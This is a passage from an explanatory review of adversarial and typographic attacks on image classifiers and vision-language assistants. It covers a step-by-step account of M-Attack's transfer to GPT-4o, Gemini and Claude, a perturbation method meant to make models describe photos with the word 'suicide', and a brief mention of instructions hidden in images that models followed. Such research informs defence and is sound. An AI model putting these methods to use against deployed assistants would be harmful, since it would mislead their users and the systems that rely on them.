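For ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.18 with four and at most 0.32 with any number, because averaging removes the parts specific to each surrogate but not the part specific to the target. Wang and colleagues found a gain of roughly this kind when they attacked four convolutional networks together with the momentum method. The success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

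Surrogate models with the same design share quirks, so varying the surrogates should help more than adding more of them. Ghost Networks, which builds its ensemble by randomly altering a single network, reached only 18.2% on ViT.

Input transformations achieve something similar with one network. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts, rotates or shuffles the picture, or mixes in a little of another picture. The network responds somewhat differently to each version, so a perturbation that works on all of them depends less on how one network processes one arrangement of pixels. The best of these methods, OPS, fooled ViT on over 90% of the pictures with only ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Such methods may need many gradients for every step, and Wang and colleagues want researchers to report how many they use. They also found that several newer methods do worse than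 older ones under equal conditions, which had gone unnoticed because the inventors of the newer methods had compared them with weak baselines.

All these rates are for any wrong label. Getting a chosen label on another network is much harder. A basic targeted attack with 300 steps on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 22.8% of pictures for VGG-16 and 2.4% for ViT. The best input transformation raised these rates to 80.5% and 41.5%. Attacking four convolutional networks together, with no other technique added, produced the chosen label on none of the pictures for ViT. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the perturbation has to push the picture towards a region that the attacked network and the unknown one both assign to the chosen class, rather than just away from the correct class.

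Typographic attacks avoid this extra difficulty because a word such as "taxi" names the same wrong answer to every model that can read it. In SCAM, every successful attack was targeted.

### Perturbations that imitate another picture

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported targeted attacks that transfer to closed commercial assistants. Its method, M-Attack, uses only public CLIP models to compute a perturbation meant to make an assistant describe one picture as if it were another.

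1. The attacker picks a target picture, for example one of a child eating cake.
2. At each step, the program cuts a random piece out of the picture under attack, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the piece to full size.
3. Three CLIP image encoders compute embeddings of the piece and of the target picture, or of a piece of the target picture.
4. The program computes the gradient of the average cosine similarity between the two and moves each pixel value by 1 out of 255 in the direction that raises it. It keeps the total change to any value within 16.
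5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 300 times.

The attack transfers because of the random cutting, which forces the perturbation to suggest the target picture in many overlapping pieces. Without the cutting, the perturbed picture came closest of all to the target picture in the surrogates' own embeddings, yet the attack had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. This is another case of overfitting, and a very pronounced one. Using one surrogate instead of three lowered success by about 40%.

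M-Attack's perturbations also look different from those of earlier methods. Li and colleagues noticed that when earlier methods failed, their perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture, like noise. About a fifth of the assistants' answers in these cases were vague and called the picture "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack's perturbations, magnified five times and sharpened, show recognisable shapes from the target picture. Encoders with small patches contribute fine details, and those with large patches the overall structure.

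Li and colleagues had each assistant describe both the attacked picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. These are the results for 100 pictures at three perturbation bounds.

| Largest change per value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
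| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The best earlier method reached 42%, 48% and 23% at 16/255. M-Attack also succeeded on GPT-4.5 95% of the time and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% of the time, so the paper's headline figure of over 90% holds only for OpenAI's models. All of these assistants date from early 2025 or before.

A threshold of 0.3 is generous. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture by hand with a few keywords and checked how many appeared in the description. For GPT-4o at 16/255, at least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, more than half matched in 54%, and all matched in 13%. Since 95 of the 100 pictures counted as successes, at least 13 of those successes had no matching keyword. GPT-4o was often wrong about what the picture showed, but it seldom described the target picture fully. The comparison with ImageNet attacks is also loose, because a description that only partly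 matches the target can count as a success, while an ImageNet classifier has to pick one label out of 1,000.

Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded in 94% of cases on o1, 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and share their vision components with the ordinary versions.

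GPT-4o lost less than 3 points to the handwritten words in SCAM, the smallest loss of any assistant tested there, but was among the easiest to mislead with a perturbation. In SCAM the assistant chose between two answers, while in the perturbation test it described a picture freely. The words in SCAM were also arbitrary, whereas each perturbation was optimised over 300 steps. Even so, an assistant's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

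One explanation is that labels and perturbations affect the encoder's output differently. The LLaVA results suggest that a label usually leaves evidence of the real object there, so a capable language model can work out that the picture shows a clock with "taxi" written next to it. A perturbation alters the evidence for the object itself, and if little of the original evidence remains, the language model can't recover it by reasoning.

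### Using words to make perturbations transfer

Printed words can also serve as an input transformation. In *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on large vision-language models and printed random words from a list of 68,250 on the picture before computing each gradient. The words only affect the gradient. The finished picture stays within 16/255 of the original, so it cannot contain legible print at full contrast. The aim was to make the model's description of an ordinary photograph include the word "suicide", which none of the descriptions did before the attack.

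The perturbations were made on two surrogate models, InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 300 photographs and 1,000 steps each. The table compares printed words with two of the transformations from the ImageNet work, random resizing (DIM) and mixing in another picture (Admix).

| Target model | Surrogate | PGD alone | Resizing | Another picture | Printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | InstructBLIP-7B | 21.6% | 49.2% | 41.5% | 53.5% |
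| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | 26.3% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | 8.6% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.3% | 4.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.7% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 25.9% |

PGD alone transferred poorly, even though each target has the same type of vision encoder as its surrogate. Perturbations made on one LLaVA-1.5 model worked on a larger one for about one picture in 43. They had to make the surrogate's language model produce a particular word, so they could overfit to the language model as well as the encoder. M-Attack avoids this by using only the embeddings, without the language model.

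Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of meaning that words add. Resizing or brightening a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat, while printing "table" on it shifts its embedding in a different direction. A perturbation that still works as the printed words keep changing must be less sensitive to the rest of the picture. Three words per step worked better than one, and nouns and verbs worked slightly better than adjectives.

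The two attacks may still exploit different weaknesses. Mixing in another picture also adds meaning, and it worked better than words on all three LLaVA-1.6 models. Words are useful here because they strongly disturb the encoder's output, which they can do only if the surrogate responds to text. The resulting perturbation still has to transfer to other models like any other perturbation.

### Different reasons for transfer

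Typographic attacks transfer between models because the models have learned the same language. Two networks can have completely different internal representations of the word "taxi" and still make the same mistake, as long as each connects the word with taxis. The attacker relies on the word's meaning, which was established before either model was trained.

Perturbations transfer only if the networks respond similarly to the same fine patterns of pixels. According to the theory that these patterns are non-robust features of the training images, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same features. Transfer is not automatic, however, since Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained on the same data. An ordinary attack probably uses some patterns that many networks respond to and others that only the surrogate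 responds to, and the remedies for overfitting make it rely more on the shared ones.

M-Attack does not quite fit this account because its perturbations contain recognisable shapes. They may transfer partly because every good vision model responds to those shapes. Whether they still work through non-robust features is an open question, which could be tested by checking how a model trained to ignore small perturbations reacts to them.

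A typographic attack fails on models that cannot read, such as the two smallest groups of CommonPool models, but it can also fail on a model that reads well. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, LLaVA-1.6 scored 63.8% with a 7B language model and 69.3% with a 34B one, and the larger model was also far harder to mislead in SCAM. Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite relationship between reading ability and robustness, so the result may depend on the models and the task.

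Perturbations should not transfer to a network that does not use the features they alter. Adversarial training aims to produce such a network, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an adversarially trained model. That model misclassified 39.7% of the pictures under the plain ten-step attack, which hardly transfers to any model, and 47.6% under MEF. Much of the 39.7% is probably the model's ordinary error rate. Almost every targeted attack produced the chosen label on at most 0.3% of pictures. The exception, OPS, did so on 45.2%, so adversarial training does not always prevent transfer.

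Replacing a model's vision encoder may stop a gradient-based perturbation from working, because a perturbation made for the old encoder has to transfer to the new one. The replacement helps against a typographic attack, such as a label with the word "taxi" on it, only if the new encoder, or the language model behind it, treats written words differently.

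## What people see in the attacked image

People can usually see and read the word in a typographic attack, while most gradient-based perturbations escape their notice. Neither attack often makes a person name the wrong object. But calling one attack visible and the other invisible runs together four different properties:

- Detectability: someone who compares the altered picture with the original can tell them apart.
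- Legibility: someone can say what the change spells or depicts.
- Suspicion: someone who sees only the altered picture thinks that something in it is out of place.
- Error: someone names the wrong object.

The table gives likely answers for a person with unlimited time to look at the picture. The entries on whether noise causes errors are based on experiments, and the rest are judgments about everyday cases.

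| Change | Detectable | Legible | Suspicious | Causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "iPod" on paper stuck to an apple | yes | yes | usually | no |
| Price tag saying "pears" on a crate of apples | yes | yes | seldom | seldom |
| Old "Bank" sign above a bakery | yes | yes | no | seldom |
| Faint word on a wall | depends on the wall | depends on the wall | seldom | no |
| Noise of up to 2/255 | hardly | no | no | hardly ever |
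| Noise of up to 32/255 | yes | seldom | may pass for poor image quality | sometimes |

The price tag is easy to read but doesn't look like an attack. A shopper who notices the apples will assume the stallholder mixed up the tags. If the fruit is in a sealed box, the tag is the shopper's only clue to what is inside, and it misleads them as well as the model. Trusting the text is sensible in that case, so a model that ignored all writing would do worse than a person.

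A shop sign isn't an attack if nobody put it there to mislead a model. A model may still label a bakery as a bank because of its sign, while a passer-by who sees bread in the window gives the sign no thought. An attacker can make an attack look equally ordinary by choosing words that suit the scene or by using a different word in each picture.

Whether people can read faint text depends on its background. A word that differs from a plain wall by 8 of the 255 steps may be readable to someone looking for it, but the same word on gravel would be hidden by the much larger differences between the stones. Cheng and colleagues found that the size, colour and opacity of the text all affect how well a typographic attack works, so a word too faint for people to notice may also affect the model less.

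Noise that people can see only when it is magnified sometimes has a recognisable shape. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people see no meaningful structure, even when magnified, in the best-known perturbation, which made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. M-Attack's magnified perturbations, by contrast, show shapes from the target picture. Someone who receives only the attacked picture can't magnify the noise separately, because that requires the original.

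### Noise in a brief glance

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on attacks transferring from image classifiers to people. They attacked ten ImageNet classifiers at once, each with an added first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. They kept the noise within an L∞ bound of 32 out of 255, which people can notice but which doesn't change what they think the picture shows when they have time to look.

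Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. The participants then pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had no noise, some had noise that pushed the classifiers towards the other class, and some had that same noise turned upside down.

The upside-down noise is an important control because it degrades the picture about as much as the attack does. The attack succeeded 57–89% of the time, depending on the class and condition, against two classifiers that the researchers had not used to compute the noise. The upside-down noise changed those classifiers' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

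People also made more mistakes with the real attack than with the upside-down noise. Accuracy was lower for 22 of 35 participants with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an average increase in the error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points. All seven researchers from the earlier paper also co-wrote this one, and the participant numbers match, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same data, not an independent confirmation.

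In another part of the experiment, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane with noise that pushed classifiers towards "dog", and choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three answer pairs, which were animals or vegetables. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly. The bound on the noise was slightly looser in this part, at 40 out of 255.

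Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with more time resist the attack by using feedback connections in the brain, which the classifiers lack. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of those with flipped noise. The researchers acknowledge that noise this strong may hide details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Feedback may still help, but brief exposure cannot fully explain the errors.

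### Smaller changes with no time limit

To test weaker noise, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with noise pushing classifiers towards "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other. Both copies obviously show an omelette, so the visible content gives no reason to prefer either. The noise was bounded at 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, limits typical of attacks on models, and participants could look for as long as they liked.

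At the smallest bound, people chose the copy that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in computing the noise did so on 85.3%. Since guessing would give 50%, a correction for guessing makes the difference clearer. If people follow the attack on a share q of trials and guess on the rest, then

q = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from guessing. This gives 4% for people and 71% for the network.

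The effect on people is small but probably not due to chance. This experiment had 389 participants, and two others of similar size gave results in the same direction. The effect grew with the bound and, in this experiment, averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four bounds. People also changed their choice depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not just choosing the sharper copy. When asked to name the object in a single picture, they made few mistakes even at a bound of 16.

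People seem to make slight use of some of the class-predicting patterns that perturbations exploit, which refines the theory that people do not use them. In a further experiment, participants were shown noise computed on a self-attention network, a design related to the vision transformer, and noise computed on a convolutional network. They chose the self-attention noise 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. It followed the edges of objects more closely, so people may be responding partly to faint changes of shape.

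### Guessing the model's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a model labelled an image designed to fool it. They used visible patterns rather than faint norm-bounded noise. Many were abstract images that a classifier confidently labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", and others looked like television static. They also used distorted digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Most of the eight experiments had about 200 participants each.

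Participants picked the classifier's label for the abstract images 74% of the time when they had two labels to choose from. With 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to these misclassifications. They made an exception for pictures covered in faint noise, such as the panda, in which they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon.

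Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of participants who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agree with the classifier. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, matching the classifier on just two pictures counts as beating chance. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the classifier by this method. In the experiments with 48 labels, average agreement was about 10%, and none of the 335 participants matched the classifier on half the pictures or more.

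One of their new experiments tested how much the choice of labels matters. A classifier labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". When the alternative labels were random, people could often rule them out by colour or shape alone. When the alternatives also suited the image, as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" did here, people's agreement with the classifier fell almost to chance over ten such images. The table shows the main results corrected for guessing.

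| Experiment | What people saw | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues | norm-bounded noise, 2/255 | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| Zhou and Firestone, 2 labels | abstract patterns | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | abstract patterns | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Zhou and Firestone, 2 labels | photographs with a noisy corner | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
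| Zhou and Firestone, 9 labels | distorted digits | 16% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, 4 random labels | abstract patterns | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, 4 competing labels | abstract patterns | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

Dujmović and colleagues also used gradients to make their own static-like images, and people chose the classifiers' labels for these no more often than chance. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten classifiers were no easier for people to interpret. When given competing labels, people agreed with the classifiers slightly less often than chance.

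Zhou and Firestone found real agreement between people and classifiers, but much of it came from a few images that resemble their label and from alternatives that were easy to rule out. Visible patterns found with gradients are therefore partly legible at best. A person may see something of a milk can in a noisy corner if "milk can" is one of two options, but can read the printed words "milk can" without being given any options.

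### Words slow people down but seldom mislead them

Conflicting text affects people mostly by slowing them down. In the Stroop task, introduced in 1935, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the original result: people took 110.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 such words, compared with 63.3 seconds for 100 plain squares. The conflict added almost half a second per item. Children who cannot yet read show little interference, and it grows as reading becomes automatic, much as typographic attacks work only on models that have learned to read.

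The loss of accuracy is much smaller. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes an online version in which 40 people typed the colour of each word. They took 859 milliseconds to start typing when word and colour matched and 1,152 when they did not, a third longer. Their error rate rose from 4.5% to 5.9%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

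A closer match to a typographic attack is picture-word interference, in which people name the object in a picture that has a word printed on it. As *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* explains, people are fastest when the word names the object, and slower with a word from the same category than with a meaningless string such as "XXXXX". In *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*, people took about 40 milliseconds longer with related words than with unrelated ones. *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming* (Fuhrmeister and Bürki, 2021) found the delay in both fast and slow answers, though it was larger in slow ones. A review, *Neural Correlates of Semantic Interference and Phonological Facilitation in Picture Naming*, notes that studies rarely report an effect on accuracy, possibly because people name nearly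 every picture correctly.

Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a Stroop test, using zero-shot classification to identify the colour in which words naming a different colour were displayed. CLIP made errors at a very high rate. The researchers point out that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down for a harder task. It runs the same computation on every picture, so a conflict that would slow a person down can only affect CLIP's answers.

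Large vision-language models also tend to answer with the word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 100 pictures of colour words, 90 of them in a mismatched ink colour. Most models named the written colour, and Kosmos-2 never named the ink. However, the question, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous, so naming the written colour was not clearly wrong. People in a Stroop experiment know they have to name the ink. A follow-up allows a fairer comparison. Its prompt told a model to ignore the word and name only the ink colour, and the model was right 31.1% of the time.

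Models that score better on ordinary colour tests may still be subject to the Stroop effect. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) describes a test that puts the question into the picture, so that the vision encoder must process both the question and the conflicting word. The paper concludes that current models have not overcome the effect.

### Picture-word interference in CLIP

The similarity between people and CLIP may be superficial. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) adapted the picture-word test to CLIP, using the ViT-B/32 version for their main results. They printed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures, giving 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words were broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 were specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then classified the images using either the broad categories or the specific ones as options. The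 table shows how often the added word changed its answer.

| Word on the picture | Choosing a broad category | Choosing a specific category |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.77% | 41.24% |
| Specific | 28.29% | 73.97% |

The word changed the answer most often when it was one of the options. It also sometimes changed the answer when it wasn't an option, and some of the new answers were related to the word in meaning, so CLIP was not only matching spellings. But the two lower rates overstate the effect of meaning because they count every changed answer, including changes to labels unrelated to the word. The words were in red in the middle of the picture, where lettering could sometimes disrupt the classification regardless of its meaning.

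How much a written word interferes with people's responses to a picture depends on how closely the two are related. Lemesle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in CLIP by measuring how similar in meaning each added word was to CLIP's original answer. The words that changed the answer were about as similar to the original answer as the words that didn't. They concluded that CLIP's image encoder represents written words separately from the things they name, even though the words often determine the answer.

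That conclusion agrees with the evidence that some attention heads process words and others process objects, but it is too strong for the multimodal neurons, which respond to both. Qraitem and colleagues also found that the name of a similar class does more damage than the name of a random class. The difference may come from how each study measured similarity. Lemesle and colleagues used word vectors, which reflect how people use words in text and so can relate "dog" to "leash". The most damaging class names in Qraitem and colleagues' study were chosen by comparing pictures, which can match things that look alike, such as a husky and a wolf.

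One common explanation of the effect in people is that the picture and the word both bring possible answers to mind, and a selection process then picks the one that suits the task. On this account, related words interfere more because they are more plausible answers. A CLIP-style model matches the image embedding to the closest caption and has no separate step for discarding an answer that came from the writing.

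### Text that people and models read differently

A person and a model may read different text in the same picture. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* with 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In their example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

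Ten people typed what they could read, and six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families did the same task. One prompt asked the models for all the text. The other explained the two layers and told the models to read the outlines first, then ignore the outlines and read the shading. In the table, a text counts as read only if every word was right, and the range covers all models and both prompts.

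| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

People read both texts in 96.0% of the full-size images. When the models offered a second text, it was usually unrelated to the shaded one, although some got a few letters right. Shrinking the images removed the sharp outlines, and the models then read the shading about as well as people did. The models can therefore recognise the shaded letters, but the outlines seem to keep them from doing so at full size. However, İncidelen and colleagues did not test either layer separately and used only one style of lettering.

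This was a reading test, so it doesn't show which layer would change a model's answer about an object. But it means that someone checking a suspicious picture can't assume the model read the same words they did. The outlines would be a poor way to hide an attack, since people read them almost perfectly. Text that only a model can read would be more useful to an attacker. İncidelen and colleagues cite work by Pathade in which models followed instructions hidden in images where people could not detect them. That attack has a different aim, but it suggests that text can affect a model even if people can't read it.

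### Who looks at the picture

Someone investigating a model's wrong answer can often identify a typographic attack without tools. They can read the word in the image, notice that it matches the answer, and cover it to see whether the answer changes. A faint perturbation has nothing they can read or cover, so they may not be able to tell the attack from an ordinary mistake.

But a legible attack can still go unnoticed if nobody looks at the image. A program may label thousands of pictures a day and refer only the uncertain cases to a person. A typographic attack may not be among those cases, since CLIP gave the chihuahua's false label, "pizza", a far higher confidence score than it had given the correct one.

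A reviewer who sees the picture can catch the attack only if the text seems out of place. The label on the apple would probably raise questions, but a price tag or a shop sign might not. Reviewers may also dismiss a word that looks odd, because they can see what the object is and may not know that a model could classify it as whatever the word says.

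## Whether the attacks survive printing, distance and a camera

A word on a piece of paper usually still misleads a model when photographed, as long as the letters in the photo are large enough to read. A faint perturbation loses much of its effect when someone prints and photographs it, and often loses the rest when the camera moves. Attackers can compute patterns that work from many distances and angles, but these are usually easy to see.

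The evidence comes from physical, simulated and digital tests. In physical tests, a camera photographs a real object. In simulated tests, a computer renders the scene. In digital tests, researchers only edit image files.

### From the object to the model's input

Editing an image file lets an attacker set every pixel value the model receives. In a physical attack, the attacker controls only the object in front of the camera, and the image changes at every stage on its way to the model.

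| Stage | What happens | Faint perturbation | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Colours come out slightly wrong | The errors can exceed the perturbation | Dark letters stay dark |
| Lighting | Brightness changes, glare appears | Mostly survives an even change | Survives unless glare or shadow hides letters |
| Distance | Fewer pixels cover the object | Fine detail averages out | Readable until the strokes are about a pixel wide |
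| Angle | The surface looks narrower | No longer lines up with the original pixels | Readable until the angle is steep |
| Blur | Neighbouring pixels mix | Ups and downs cancel | Small letters run together |
| Compression | Fine detail disappears | Often disappears with it | Large letters survive |
| Resizing | The frame shrinks to the model's input size | Averages out further | Small letters vanish |

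Suppose a perturbation raises or lowers every pixel value by 8 out of 255, with signs that vary independently from pixel to pixel. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width and height averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which reduces the typical change to 8/√16, or 2. If the picture also contains letters 128 steps darker than the wall, with strokes 20 pixels wide, shrinking narrows the strokes to 5 pixels but leaves their contrast with the wall unchanged.

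Misalignment weakens a perturbation even more than averaging does. In the linear classifier described earlier, a perturbation with ε = 4/255 raised the score by 23.6 because the change to each pixel had the same sign as that pixel's weight. If the photograph is shifted by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring weight instead. In the extreme case where neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect drops to about 0.06, the same as for random noise. Real networks respond similarly to slightly shifted pictures, so a shift doesn't remove the whole effect, but a perturbation that depends on exact positions is still fragile.

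Text also becomes harder to read at a distance, at an angle or behind an obstacle. A letter of height h at distance D is about F·h/D pixels tall in the frame, where F depends on the lens and the resolution. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a frame 1,920 pixels across, F is about 1,660. A letter 3 cm tall is then 50 pixels tall from one metre away and 10 pixels tall from five. But if the program shrinks the whole frame to 224 pixels across, a common input size for CLIP, the letter is only 5.8 pixels tall from one metre and 1.2 from five, and nobody could read it at the smaller size. Turning the sign away from the camera by 60 degrees halves the width of the letters in the frame, and turning it by 80 degrees leaves 17% of their width. An obstacle can also turn one word into another, since covering the first letter of "pear" leaves "ear".

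### Photographs of printed perturbations

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the first physical test of small perturbations. They had full access to Inception v3 and used it to alter image files. They printed the clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, roughly head-on and in ordinary indoor light. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures.

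They defined a destruction rate to measure how much of the attack was lost. It takes the pictures that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when attacked, and gives the share it got right again after they were printed and photographed. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures.

| Attack | ε (of 255) | Accuracy, attacked file | Accuracy, photo of attacked picture | Accuracy, photo of clean picture | Destruction rate |
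|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| One step | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Several steps | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Several steps | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Several steps, towards the least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Several steps, towards the least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

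At ε = 16, the attack that was most effective on digital image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues explain that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are more likely to disappear in a photograph. The same trade-off appeared when attacks were transferred to other networks, where ten-step attacks made on ResNet-50 worked less well than one-step attacks.

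Printing only the pictures that had already fooled the classifier with high confidence helped the one-step attack at ε = 16, which lowered accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%. For the several-step attack, the same selection raised accuracy from 49.0% to 60.0%, making the attack weaker. A perturbation that fools the classifier with high confidence as a digital file can therefore be less likely to survive printing and photographing.

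Kurakin and colleagues also applied each change separately to 1,000 image files to find out which ones destroy the attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary several-step attacks, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the several-step attacks. This fits the arithmetic above, since blur removes the differences between neighbouring pixels, while an even change in brightness preserves them.

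The conditions of the physical test favoured the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, notes that the printed pictures seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera with small variations in lighting, distance and angle.

### A camera that moves

A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that this variation defeats adversarial perturbations. Lu, Sibai and colleagues attacked YOLO, a detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as naming them. They printed 100 photographs of stop signs on A4 paper, along with three attacked versions of each, and photographed the pages from two distances.

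| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Several-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

From half a metre, the several-step attack more than halved the detection rate. From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the attacked signs about as often as the unaltered ones, and the destruction rate for this attack rose from 32% to 86%. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for the attacks to prevent. Lu and colleagues used large perturbations, allowing changes of 51 out of 255 for the one-step attack, and they report that smaller changes worked even less well.

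A perturbation can work better from farther away. Lu and colleagues also computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier and tested the printed signs on YOLO. From half a metre, YOLO detected 47% of the signs altered by the one-step attack and 67% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%. The perturbations made for the classifier were coarser, so the camera could probably still capture them at the greater distance. The range of distances at which a pattern works seems to depend on how fine it is.

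Lu and colleagues fixed poster-sized printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one attacked sign for a sports ball in two frames and made few other mistakes. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

Their evidence is good for perturbations computed for a single fixed view, but those are the easiest to disrupt. They acknowledged that their attack on the detector was not ideal and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

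### Optimising over many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a method for doing so in the same month. They call it expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the probability of the wrong label for one image, it maximises the average over many ways in which a camera might see that image:

maximise over x′: E over t∼T of [log P(yₜ | t(x′))]

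subject to: E over t∼T of [d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

- x is the original picture or surface pattern, and x′ is the altered one.
- t is one possible transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting, and T is the range of transformations from which the attacker draws at random.
- P(yₜ | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label yₜ after the transformation.
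- d measures the visible difference, and ε limits its average over all views.

The attack then proceeds much like PGD.

1. The program draws a batch of random transformations and applies each to the current pattern.
2. It computes the gradient of the log-probability for every resulting view, back through the transformation to the pattern.
3. It averages the gradients and changes the pattern in that direction.
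4. It repeats this with new transformations.

The logarithm heavily penalizes a pattern that fails in any one view. Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.001 from the side, and another gives it 0.5 from both. The average log-probabilities are −3.46 and −0.69, so the second scores higher. Averaging also removes the parts of the gradient that help in only one view, much as random resizing and cropping help a perturbation transfer to another network. The two problems are closely related, since in both the attacker wants a pattern that works in conditions they can't compute exactly.

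For a solid object, the transformation is the rendering. The program draws the object from a random direction and distance, with the pattern on its surface, and traces every pixel of the drawing back to a point on that surface. Athalye and colleagues also allowed for printer error, by letting each colour channel vary from 70% to 130% of its intended value, and for lighting that ranged from half to double.

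"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested two 3D-printed objects on Inception v3: a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The test used 100 photographs of each object, taken from many viewpoints.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

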